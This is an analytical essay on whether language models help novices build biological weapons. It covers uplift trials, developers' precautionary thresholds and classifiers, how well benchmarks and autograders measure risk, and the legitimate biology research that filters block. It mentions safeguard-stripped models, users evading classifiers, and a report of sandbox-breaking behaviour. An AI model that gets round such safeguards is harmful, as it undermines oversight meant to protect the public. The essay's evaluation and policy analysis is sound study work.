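The case does refute a broad version of the sceptics' claim, that nobody can do difficult technical work without an apprenticeship. A patient and highly motivated person can sometimes replace a teacher with documents and repeated attempts. This matters for biology too, because many sceptics assume that a lone amateur would give up or fail to recover from his first mistakes.

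The man's success in building a bomb is a much weaker guide to whether he would have succeeded with a pathogen. A complicated procedure can still be learned if the materials behave the same way each time, and chemicals do so far more reliably than living things. When an experiment with an organism fails, a beginner may be unable to tell whether he made a mistake or the organism changed. Aum Shinrikyo's record supports this, since the group succeeded with a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones. Brent and McKelvey also chose a man who succeeded. To know how often self-taught people can build a bomb, we would need to know how many tried and failed.

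Breivik had no language model, so his case shows how far someone could get with the internet alone. If a determined amateur could do the same in biology, the danger would be greater than sceptics believe. But an internet-only control group would then also do well, so a model's uplift might be small. Brent and McKelvey therefore need their conversations with models, as well as the Breivik case, to argue that models increase the danger.

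### How long a beginner needs to learn

Jia and colleagues call the tacit-knowledge barrier a myth in the title of SecureBio's reply, but their argument is narrower. They accept that expert judgement is a legitimate barrier for novices. They object to equating it with basic laboratory skill, which they say most people can learn in weeks.

As evidence, they cite the number of people who already have such skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. About 7,500 students, including high-school pupils, enter iGEM each year, a competition in engineering biological systems. Amateurs also work in community laboratories or at home. Jia and colleagues add that training material is widely available and that many laboratory procedures tolerate a fair amount of error.

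In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI instead compares biology to plumbing or surgery, trades that people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times under supervision. Her main example is pipetting, the transfer of small, measured amounts of liquid, which almost every biological experiment involves. She says students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before it works.

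These two accounts conflict less than they appear to. Someone could make 50 attempts in a few days, and Jia and colleagues allow weeks for a beginner to learn simple manual techniques without supervision. The main disagreement is over whether basic skills are enough to do serious harm. Jia and colleagues say the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills, while Olvera thinks the work depends on feel and judgement that take years to develop. Nobody can settle this in public, because the best evidence for a simple path would be a description of it.

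The student numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but not how many would manage it alone and in secret. Biology students have teachers, equipped laboratories and classmates, and they can ask for help without arousing suspicion.

As with the Breivik case, a low barrier does not by itself mean that models make a large difference. If a novice can learn basic techniques in weeks from material already available, a model might shorten those weeks without changing who succeeds. Models would make more difference if manual skill were easy to acquire and poor judgement held attackers back, because a good tutor can partly supply judgement. Jia and colleagues leave the question of how AI changes these barriers to a later essay.

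### Old failures and new tools

All five programmes in the table ended before 2000, and *Barriers to Bioweapons* came out eight years before ChatGPT. Whether their failures predict failure now depends on why the programmes failed.

A model would do little about some of the causes of failure. It can't give untrained people hands-on skill, stop leaders from setting impossible deadlines or make members of a secretive group trust each other. Other failures came from misunderstanding, and a model might have helped with those. In a 2023 paper on AI and biological misuse, Sandbrink hypothesized that Aum Shinrikyo's lead scientist may have missed a basic point that a chatbot readily explains. He left open whether a chatbot would have taught the cult any better than a search engine. Since the cult failed at every stage, correcting one misunderstanding might only have brought it to the next problem.

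Some researchers who stress tacit knowledge agree that technology can erode it. Revill and Jefferson conclude that information and communications technology has contributed to the "partial erosion" of some aspects of it. Marris and colleagues quote a background paper for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention that made a similar claim about online communities and ready-made kits. They also cite an article that went further and described synthetic biology as a "sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for tacit knowledge.

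Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responded to such predictions by arguing that new machines rarely automate a whole task. People still do some of it by hand, and they need skill to notice when a machine makes a mistake. If the machines contained all the necessary knowledge, everyone who used them would get equally good results, but studies show that results vary.

Her answer is more convincing about machines and manuals than about chatbots. A chatbot, unlike the other two, can discuss why a particular attempt failed, which is the part of an apprenticeship that conversation can most easily imitate. But it can also misdiagnose the failure, and a novice may then repeat the mistake with more confidence. The old failures are therefore good evidence that documents and equipment aren't enough, but weaker evidence about chatbots. Active Site's laboratory trial tested help from chatbots directly.

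### The 2023 critique of the alarming studies

Sceptics also say that the studies behind the concern about biological risk could not support it. To check this, *Propaganda or Science* followed up every citation about biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That paper argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly for anyone to download and modify.

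Some citations led to general background on what models can do, and others to statements by AI companies. Anthropic, for example, said that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that the models' effects on an attacker's abilities were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It did not publish the data. The critique counted this as some evidence, but outsiders could not examine how Anthropic had reached its judgement.

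The scientific citations mostly led back to the MIT classroom exercise, which had no control group. The critique also examined the follow-up by Gopal, Esvelt and others, in which participants with some knowledge of biology asked an openly released model with its safeguards removed how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They found several of the necessary steps but not all. The researchers had already found every step in publications and online, but they didn't test how far the participants would have got with a search engine.

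Gopal and colleagues replied to this objection in their paper. They said they were claiming only that models make information quicker to understand and that ease affects what people try to do, not that models provide information people can't get elsewhere. The critique answers with a hypothetical in which search engines arrive in 2020 and researchers make the same argument against them. The parallel is partly fair. Ease probably does affect behaviour, but anyone who uses that as a reason to restrict a technology has to measure how much easier it makes the task.

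The best argument here is that the experiments had no comparison group. They could show that a model gives out worrying information but could never show that it adds nothing, so their alarming results are poor evidence that models help people carry out attacks.

The critique is less convincing about motives. It notes that one charity, Open Philanthropy, had funded SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and suggests that the charity may have wanted studies that would support a ban it already favoured. The funding also fits another explanation the critique allows, that everyone involved simply overlooked the need for a control group.

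Forum readers pointed out that the critique had overstated what the policy paper proposed. According to a footnote, the paper does not claim that existing models are already too risky. It recommends that developers assess each model and hold back any whose risks outweigh its benefits. Another reader argued that a model able to help cure cancer would probably help with biological weapons too. A supporter of open models agreed that the argument that AI is useless for making weapons would eventually fail, but noted that paper and electric light are useful for that too. He wanted evidence that AI helps more with weapons than it does with everything else.

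### The audit of 2024

Peppin and colleagues' review appeared thirteen months later and covered more careful work. It found four studies of whether language models help people gather information and plan an attack. Three compared participants who had a model with others who had only the internet. RAND's trial of written plans, with 45 participants, and OpenAI's study, with 100, found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not say how many people took part.

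From this, Peppin and colleagues concluded that the publicly available models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack. They also found no study linking better information to success at the later stages, such as producing an agent. To show how much an attacker needs besides information, they cite estimates by Esvelt and Luca Righetti that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Someone worried about AI could use the same number to argue that there might be many more attackers if models supplied the skill.

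The review slightly overstates its evidence. It says that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, but its own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. A small trial can also miss a real effect, and the review notes that the samples were limited. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, took part in all three studies with an internet comparison, so they were not fully independent. Several of the review's authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which, like Anthropic, sell language models and have a commercial interest in the answer.

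Peppin and colleagues were still right that the published evidence did not justify confident claims of danger. They recommended that researchers study the whole sequence of steps an attacker would have to complete, and pay more attention to AI tools built for biology. However, both audits assessed evidence about older models, so neither shows whether the models of 2026 add little. The studies Peppin and colleagues reviewed used systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the 2023 critique covered even earlier evidence.

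### Sceptics in 2026

Some experts who have seen newer models remain doubtful. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times in May 2026 that producing a working virus is harder than the basic description suggests. Researchers have to understand why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it, which they can't learn from a textbook alone. According to the article, language models are starting to help with such problems. Gustavo Palacios, the Mount Sinai virologist who reviewed transcripts for the New York Times, compared viruses to complex machines, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

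In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that models help substantially with research and planning, but argues that an attacker has to complete a series of steps, most of them physical. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all seven work is below 1%. Making one step certain would double that chance, but it would still be under 2%.

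Her calculation assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. With up to three independent tries, the chance of completing a step rises from 50% to 87.5%, and the chance of completing all seven rises to about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, because someone who doesn't understand why a step failed will probably fail the same way again. Each attempt also takes time and materials. The attacker's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether they can learn from failure. Imperiale considers this the difficult part, and it is where a model would help most if its advice was good.

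In September 2026, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford who wrote a report on biosecurity, gave perhaps the most direct sceptical judgement of current models. According to Enikos, he thinks models such as Claude have not yet radically changed the level of risk and that their net effect on it is fairly limited. That month, Anthropic disclosed the suspicious research it had blocked, and Endy welcomed the company's monitoring, provided its account is accurate. Like the testimony of the scientists who are alarmed, his judgement is an expert's opinion and not a measurement. He thinks the effect could grow as developers improve models designed specifically for biological research.

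## The case for acting because uplift cannot be ruled out

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI said that nobody had proved their models gave novices serious help with biological weapons, but that their tests could no longer rule it out. They therefore added protections without waiting for proof.

Both companies' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must protect a model more strongly. The policies are hard to apply when a model may or may not have reached a threshold.

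### Who has to prove what

People who want to restrict a product usually have to show that it is dangerous. Peppin and colleagues' 2024 review and the 2023 forum critique held the warnings about language models to that standard. The developers' policies instead put the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic explained when it released Claude Opus 4 that its policy required stronger protections for any model that reached a threshold, and for any model it had not yet determined to be far enough below one.

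The same study can then support opposite decisions. RAND's small trial of written plans, for example, found no significant uplift, but a trial that small could easily miss a real effect. Under the usual standard, which requires proof of danger, the result is a reason not to restrict the model. It falls short of the developers' standard, which requires proof of safety. A weak test therefore makes restrictions less likely under the usual standard and more likely under the developers' standard.

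The argument for shifting the burden of proof is that one possible mistake is far worse than the other. Adding unneeded protections wastes some computing power and blocks some legitimate questions, while leaving out needed ones may contribute to a massacre. If, for illustration, the second mistake is a thousand times as bad as the first, protections are worth adding when the chance that the model needs them is more than about 1 in 1,000. No trial with a few dozen volunteers could show that the chance is lower than that.

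This arithmetic should count only the harm that the protections would prevent, which is less than the total if attackers can get round them or use another model. If the stakes are high enough, the same reasoning would also justify protections on almost any chatbot, however weak, because no test can show that a risk is zero. A developer therefore has to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept.

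The position has support outside the industry. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI's 2025 decision to act "even without definitive evidence of risk" and recommended the approach to other developers.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's decision of May 2025 is the best documented example. The threshold in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did not say which attacks it had in mind, because it didn't want to encourage anyone to try them. It said it worried mainly about help over a long project with many exchanges, and much less about single facts that anyone could look up.

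Anthropic then tested the model with a trial of written plans, long conversations with biodefence specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, and a set of automated tasks. Where it could, it used a version of the model without refusal training, because refusals can hide what an attacker could get from the model after defeating the safeguards.

Anthropic had set reassuring and worrying levels for most of the tests. According to the model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, which includes its safety tests), uplift of 2.8 times or less in the trial would keep the risk acceptable, and uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would rule out the need for stronger protections, and a score above 80% would be a sign that the model needed them. Scores in between would require more testing.

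The results were mixed. Opus 4 scored above 80% on one virology task and between the two limits on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and below the threshold for concern of 27. Deloitte's specialists thought it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they also saw errors that would have stopped many attackers.

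Uplift in the trial was 2.53 times, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company considered the figure too close to the limit to rule out the need for protections. That was a reasonable reading of a trial with eight to ten people per group, but it means that the decision depended on a margin of error that Anthropic had not specified in advance, rather than on the preset limit. Anthropic attributed the 2.8 and the 5 to its threat analysis but withheld the details, so outsiders can't tell why the limit was 2.8 and not 2 or 4.

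The tests were only part of the reason for the decision. After releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections ready early and expected to need practice running them.

The new protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), had two parts. Classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor users' requests and the model's answers, blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. More than a hundred security controls made it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold that requires ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further testing showed it hadn't. It released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4,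 without them because its trial result of 1.7 times was well below the limit.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate software for the user. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated the launch as High as a precaution. It repeated this explanation almost word for word when it released GPT-5.

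Readers can easily mistake OpenAI's "High capability" classification for a finding, because the label sounds like a test result. Fortune (2025), for example, reported that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, which OpenAI had said it could not establish.

OpenAI also had less evidence from trials with people than Anthropic did. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed only one trial, which Anthropic ran for its Claude 4 models. It listed none for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, presumably omitting OpenAI's earlier study because the comparison covered only recent models. A company can't rule out uplift if it hasn't compared how people perform with and without its model. A company may therefore say "we cannot rule it out" because its tests gave worrying results, or because it never ran the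 test that could have reassured it.

Google DeepMind's equivalent is the "critical capability level" in its Frontier Safety Framework. For biological and similar weapons, the lowest level concerns help to people with limited resources. The company also sets an "alert threshold" below each level, so that it studies a model more closely before the model reaches that level. In August 2025 Google said that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert threshold for this kind of help, which does not mean it had reached the level itself. Setting a separate alert threshold has an advantage over how Anthropic handled the 2.53 result, because the company has to choose its safety margin before it sees the score.

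### What Anthropic claimed in 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

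In June 2026 Anthropic applied both to a single underlying model, which it released as Claude Fable 5, for the public with extra filters, and Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users. In the system card, Anthropic said it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes CB-1. It treated Mythos 5 as having those capabilities and said it would do so by default unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary, whereas in 2025 it had described its precaution as provisional.

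Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this a "much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up expert teams working on new weapons and materially improve their chances. The main evidence against CB-2 was that the model rarely came up with anything new and had poor judgement, continuing with a plan even after detecting a flaw in it. The main evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant disease, in which two of three teams of general biologists using the model outperformed every team that included a specialist. Anthropic could not check whether the model's biological designs would work.

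Anthropic's handling of CB-2 appears inconsistent with its handling of CB-1. Under the rule it explained in 2025, a model automatically got the stronger protections unless it was clearly below a threshold. The company still follows that rule when it is unsure about CB-1. But although it described Mythos 5 as near the border of CB-2, it weighed the evidence and decided that the model probably had not crossed that threshold. That decision used the ordinary standard of proof, which the third position was supposed to replace.

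The company was more cautious in practice than in its verdict. It added new classifiers to Fable 5 to restrict advanced biology, and gave only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. It also conceded that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining the unprotected model, for instance by stealing the weights. It judged the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons to be low, but higher than for any of its previous models.

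Later cards repeat the pattern. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September, it judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and it then treated the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did not trigger CB-2 either.

The company's wording has become firmer, though. In June it treated the model "as having" CB-1 capabilities because it couldn't be sure. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explained the filters to frustrated users and said the company's assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". The September card said outright that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities.

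These claims about uplift need a comparison to support them. The June card describes a chemical trial in which some participants had only the internet, but Anthropic mentions no such control group for its biological trial, which had five teams. The evidence may well have grown stronger over the summer, but what the company published in June supports "we can't rule it out" better than it supports the August sentence.

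### Companies that judge their own models

The developer chooses the actor, designs most of the tests, sets the level and interprets the result, and it also sells the model. Critics usually worry that it will play down the danger to avoid delay. It could also exaggerate the danger, because customers may pay more for a model described as too powerful for general release. The incentives probably differ between thresholds. Once a company has built the protections for CB-1, it loses little by admitting that another model needs them. Anthropic could lose far more by admitting that a model has crossed CB-2, because its protections against that danger are, by its own account, still under development.

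The company can also rewrite the threshold, as Anthropic did in 2026. ConductAtlas's *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that CB-2 used to cover help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model now meets the threshold only if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The change matters for Mythos 5, which the company thinks can help expert teams but can't replace most top specialists. Going by ConductAtlas's summary, the model might have met the old description. The new wording is more precise, which is an improvement, but Anthropic adopted it shortly before releasing the model that came closest to the threshold.

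Outsiders can check only part of this. The US government runs nuclear tests on Anthropic's models but gives the company only high-level findings, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader assessment of all its models, has a section on its redactions. Some of this secrecy does not keep dangerous details from attackers. A company could explain how it arrived at a limit of 2.8, or what result would count as crossing CB-2, without describing any weapon.

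The blogger thezvi makes this complaint about the November card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees that the model should not have triggered CB-2, but he sees scores rising with each release and no statement of how high they would have to go to trigger it. He calls the process "a function of vibes" and doubts that it will catch a sudden jump by some model.

Outside organisations do take part in the testing. Deloitte graded the plans in the 2025 trial, SecureBio helped build several of the automated tests, and a firm called Frontier Design ran the plant-disease exercise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Frontier Design, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group METR all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release. These checks make it harder for a company to hide or overlook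 a bad result, but the outside testers only advise, and an Anthropic officer makes the final decision.

Others work only from what the company publishes. Three weeks after the Opus 4 decision, Ho and Berg (2025) asked in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* whether such tests measure an amateur's chance of developing a weapon at all. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 and pointed out that it depends heavily on tests that need many hours of expert labour. MCNAIR knew of no automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026. Exercises with specialist panels are probably more informative than automated tests, but outsiders can't easily repeat them.

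### Whether the precaution can end

Another objection is that a company may never be able to rule out uplift. To lift the protections, it would have to show that uplift is absent or small, which its tests couldn't do before. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the ASL-3 protections from Opus 4, but by June 2026 it was putting the ASL-3 classifiers on all its leading models.

A company that already has adequate protections in place also has less reason to find out whether they are needed. In the June card, Anthropic said that in this situation it may analyse less closely whether a model has crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. This is a sensible use of the company's time, but it deprives the public dispute over uplift of evidence that only a developer could easily produce. The longer the protections stay on, the less anyone learns about whether they were necessary.

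The developers can fairly reply that models keep getting better. Even if the precaution was premature for Opus 4, its successors might already need it, and removing it in between would have achieved little. Developers also don't reach the same conclusion about every new model. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model than Mythos 5, would give only limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. The default assumption about the best models does look permanent, but Anthropic has narrowed its filters, and the amount of biology they block has changed a good deal within months.

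### What biologists lose

In biology, it is unusually hard to separate good requests from bad ones. Anthropic points out that scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that a common drug for high blood pressure came from research on snake venom. A classifier strict enough to stop a persistent attacker will therefore also block some requests from medical researchers.

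When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions, which went instead to an older, weaker Claude model. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers. Anthropic replied that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filters. In August it announced changes that cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests, mostly for everyday questions about health and education. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Help Net Security reports that version 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than version 5.1.

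These figures show how far the blocking has fallen but don't measure how much legitimate work it still prevents. Less is lost than under a complete ban, because a diverted user still gets an answer from a capable model. Being diverted hardly matters for most students, but the difference between the best model and the next best could be considerable for a laboratory working on a new antiviral drug. Drug research is also where Anthropic expects AI to do the most good.

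Developers mainly respond by vetting people. Under the 2025 scheme, organisations could get exemptions from some filters if they had an established relationship with Anthropic and passed checks on their legitimacy, security and past conduct. By September 2026 Anthropic had developed an access programme for advanced biology with the US government, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply through a verification programme. Vetting suits the problem well because the danger depends more on who is asking than on what they ask. But it favours large, well-connected institutions, since a new company, or a university that Anthropic has never dealt with, will find it harder to show that it qualifies.

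Some scientists object more to the power AI companies have over research than to the inconvenience. After Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked five users' biological research, a professor told the journal Science he was worried that such companies can decide which research is dangerous and "then they can just shut it down". In *Anthropic Park 2*, the virologist Wain-Hobson quotes the remark with little sympathy. He says all five users hid their identities and tried to get round the safeguards, which is not how conscientious researchers behave. He also quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, who thought scientists could have done all of the work without AI, but that models made the methods accessible to more people.

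Wain-Hobson is right that concealment is a bad sign, and a company that sees it has good reason to stop helping. The professor's complaint is about who should make such decisions in general, and the law offers little guidance on that. Gounder (2026) points out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic blocked the five users voluntarily and that no legal safeguards back up its choice. A biologist blocked by mistake therefore depends on the company to correct the error, and the public depends on it to keep blocking the right people.

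## Tests of what the models know about biology

Anthropic and OpenAI relied partly on benchmarks when they said they could no longer rule out that their models might seriously help novices. In June 2025 Ho and Berg reviewed developers' published reports and found that benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's tests for biological risk, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

A model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have. A benchmark can help show whether a model has the knowledge that an attacker would lack, but it can't measure uplift.

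### The Virology Capabilities Test

Someone can know a lot of textbook biology and still not know why an experiment failed. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to find out whether models can help with such failures. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. Of these, 221 include an image, because virologists often have to judge a result by eye.

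To write the questions for *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience and an average of nearly six. Sixty-eight experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, without either side knowing who the other was. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions with a search engine, and SecureBio removed the ones they could answer.

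The last step makes the test relevant to the sceptics' argument that models only repeat what anyone can look up. If a model does well on questions that non-experts couldn't answer by searching, it is giving answers that those people didn't get from a search engine. A more patient searcher might still have found them, so this step doesn't prove that the answers are missing from the internet.

The test covers methods that could be used for harmful or peaceful purposes, and methods closely related to them. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods and a small amount of material that it thought too hazardous. Virologists use every technique on the test in ordinary research, so a high score shows that a model can help with virology but doesn't show that it knows how to make a weapon.

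### Why the experts scored 22%

To get a human score for comparison, SecureBio asked virologists which methods they knew best and gave each of them questions on those methods. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access.

The format is part of the explanation. The virologists took the version SecureBio recommends, in which the test-taker must select every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly. If the judgements are independent, the expert gets the whole question right about 24% of the time (0.75⁵), compared with about 3% for someone guessing at random. A person who knows the subject fairly well can therefore score 22%.

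The question writers also deliberately chose problems on which people are likely to fail without experienced guidance. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and one virologist working alone may not reach the same answers. SecureBio admits that its experts did worse on the test than it had expected. In a real laboratory, they would have asked a colleague or repeated the experiment.

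"Better than an expert" therefore means better than an expert working alone on a very strict test. The low average doesn't mean that virologists are usually wrong about their own work.

### How the models score

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist, and later models have scored well above that level. The first three results in the table come from SecureBio's article, the fourth from SecureBio's pre-release assessment of GPT-5.5, and the last from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports tests that SecureBio ran.

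| Model | Date | VCT score | Share of experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Early 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | Early 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% | – |

The last column is a fairer comparison than the scores because it compares a model with each expert on only the questions that expert answered. The models answered all 322 questions, while each virologist answered only those in their specialty, so the 43.8% and 22.1% scores are based on different sets of questions.

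GPT-5.5 was the second model to beat every virologist who took the test, after Gemini 3.1 Pro. Astra's score of 57.8%, which leaves out any questions it refused to answer, was the highest SecureBio had seen up to then.

SecureBio has built similar tests on other topics: one on basic molecular biology, one on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying, and one on rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 also outscored the human experts on these, except for one who had answered only two questions. Newer models don't always score higher, though. Astra scored 61.6% on the test of rare knowledge, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 67.6%.

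SecureBio attributes the high scores to models having read many specialists' remarks, which are scattered across papers, online forums and patents. A virologist might ask several colleagues about a failed experiment, each with years of experience in a technique, and a model can offer something like their combined advice. The scores are good evidence that models have learned a lot of the tacit knowledge that can be written down, but they don't measure manual skill.

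SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that did this well would make them more productive in the laboratory, and almost all expected large gains. None of them was using one at the time, so their answers were predictions.

### Results from other tests

LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests from the research organisation FutureHouse, is older and easier than VCT. Its ProtocolQA section gives the model published laboratory procedures with errors added, and the model has to find the errors. Ho and Berg think ProtocolQA is the weaker measure of biological risk because the errors are artificial, the procedures come from biology in general, and an attacker could look up the correct version.

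OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA that requires written answers, and has built a harder test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves that are not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. For each procedure, they wrote three questions describing a mistake and the failure that followed. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold for concern. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals.

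The pattern holds across benchmarks that different people wrote for different purposes. Ho and Berg charted eleven of them, using figures mainly from Lenni Justen's 2025 comparison of models with human experts, but also from developers' reports and a RAND benchmarking study by Dev and colleagues (2025). The models mostly scored below the experts in early 2023. By 2025 they scored clearly above them and were approaching a perfect score on most of the tests.

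These tests vary a good deal in what they measure. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which appears in many developers' reports, consists of multiple-choice questions that Ho and Berg compare to a science quiz. Its designers mainly wanted to check whether a model had "unlearned" hazardous information. A near-perfect score on it is much weaker evidence that a model can give useful help than a middling score on VCT.

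Government testers have reached similar results with private questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry. Experts scored 38% in biology. Models first outscored the experts in early 2024, and the best models now do 60% better in relative terms, which means they score about 61%. On the troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models did almost 90% better, which puts them a little above 80%.

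The institute also tested how well models give advice about images, such as photographs of bacterial colonies, using questions phrased as a novice might ask them. Models did much worse than experts until mid-2025, when some did better than the experts. This result is the most relevant to an untrained attacker, because a beginner often can't describe what has gone wrong but can photograph it.

The institute's experts differ somewhat from SecureBio's virologists. Most of its comparisons used people with doctorates in a relevant subject "or equivalent professionals", which could include someone with four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know the field well without having done much laboratory work, which would make the experts easier to outscore. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because models also outscored virologists answering questions in their own specialties.

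Together, the tests are strong evidence that today's best models have the written knowledge a novice would need. People can still dispute whether a novice could get that knowledge from the models and use it.

### Grading by machine

A computer can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing it with the key. Marking a written answer, such as a laboratory procedure several pages long, takes expertise, and experts are slow and expensive. Testers therefore often use another language model as an "autograder". They give it the answer and a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and it counts how many of them the answer includes.

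In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2025) had eleven models answer biology questions and write instructions for common laboratory techniques, then scored the responses with an autograder. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both long since replaced, did best. In preliminary checks, the autograder scored answers about as well as human experts using the same rubrics, though Persaud and colleagues say a more rigorous study is needed to confirm this.

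The rubrics caused problems, particularly over the order of steps and the clarity of the wording. Such problems can lead to wrong scores. If a rubric checks for each step separately, a procedure can get full marks with its steps in an order that would never work. If a criterion is vague, two graders may read it differently. A correct method may lose marks because the rubric doesn't include it, and an answer that contains everything on the list may get full marks despite a mistake that would ruin the experiment. SecureBio's test of rare knowledge is meant to catch such mistakes by also listing things that an answer must not say.

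These errors remain even when the autograder agrees with human experts, because the experts used the same rubrics. If a rubric gives points for a procedure that wouldn't work, both the autograder and the experts will give those points. Agreement shows that a model can replace the human grader, but not that the scores are right.

A better check is to carry out the procedure. The UK AI Security Institute uses an autograder to score written procedures out of ten, where a score below five means that an essential part is missing. It then tried some of the procedures in a laboratory to see whether the scores were reliable. In late 2024, models produced procedures that passed for the first time. The institute still describes checking its autograders as a significant part of its work.

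The answer key can be wrong even when no autograder is involved, in which case a model loses marks for answering correctly. SecureBio noticed a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. It was reasonable to assume that the models were mistaken when they knew less than the experts, but that assumption gets weaker as models improve.

### Scores that are too high

A question written by an expert contains part of the answer, because the expert knows which details of a failed experiment matter and includes them. A beginner might leave them out or not notice the failure. A model's score on such questions therefore shows how well it helps someone who can describe a problem as a specialist would.

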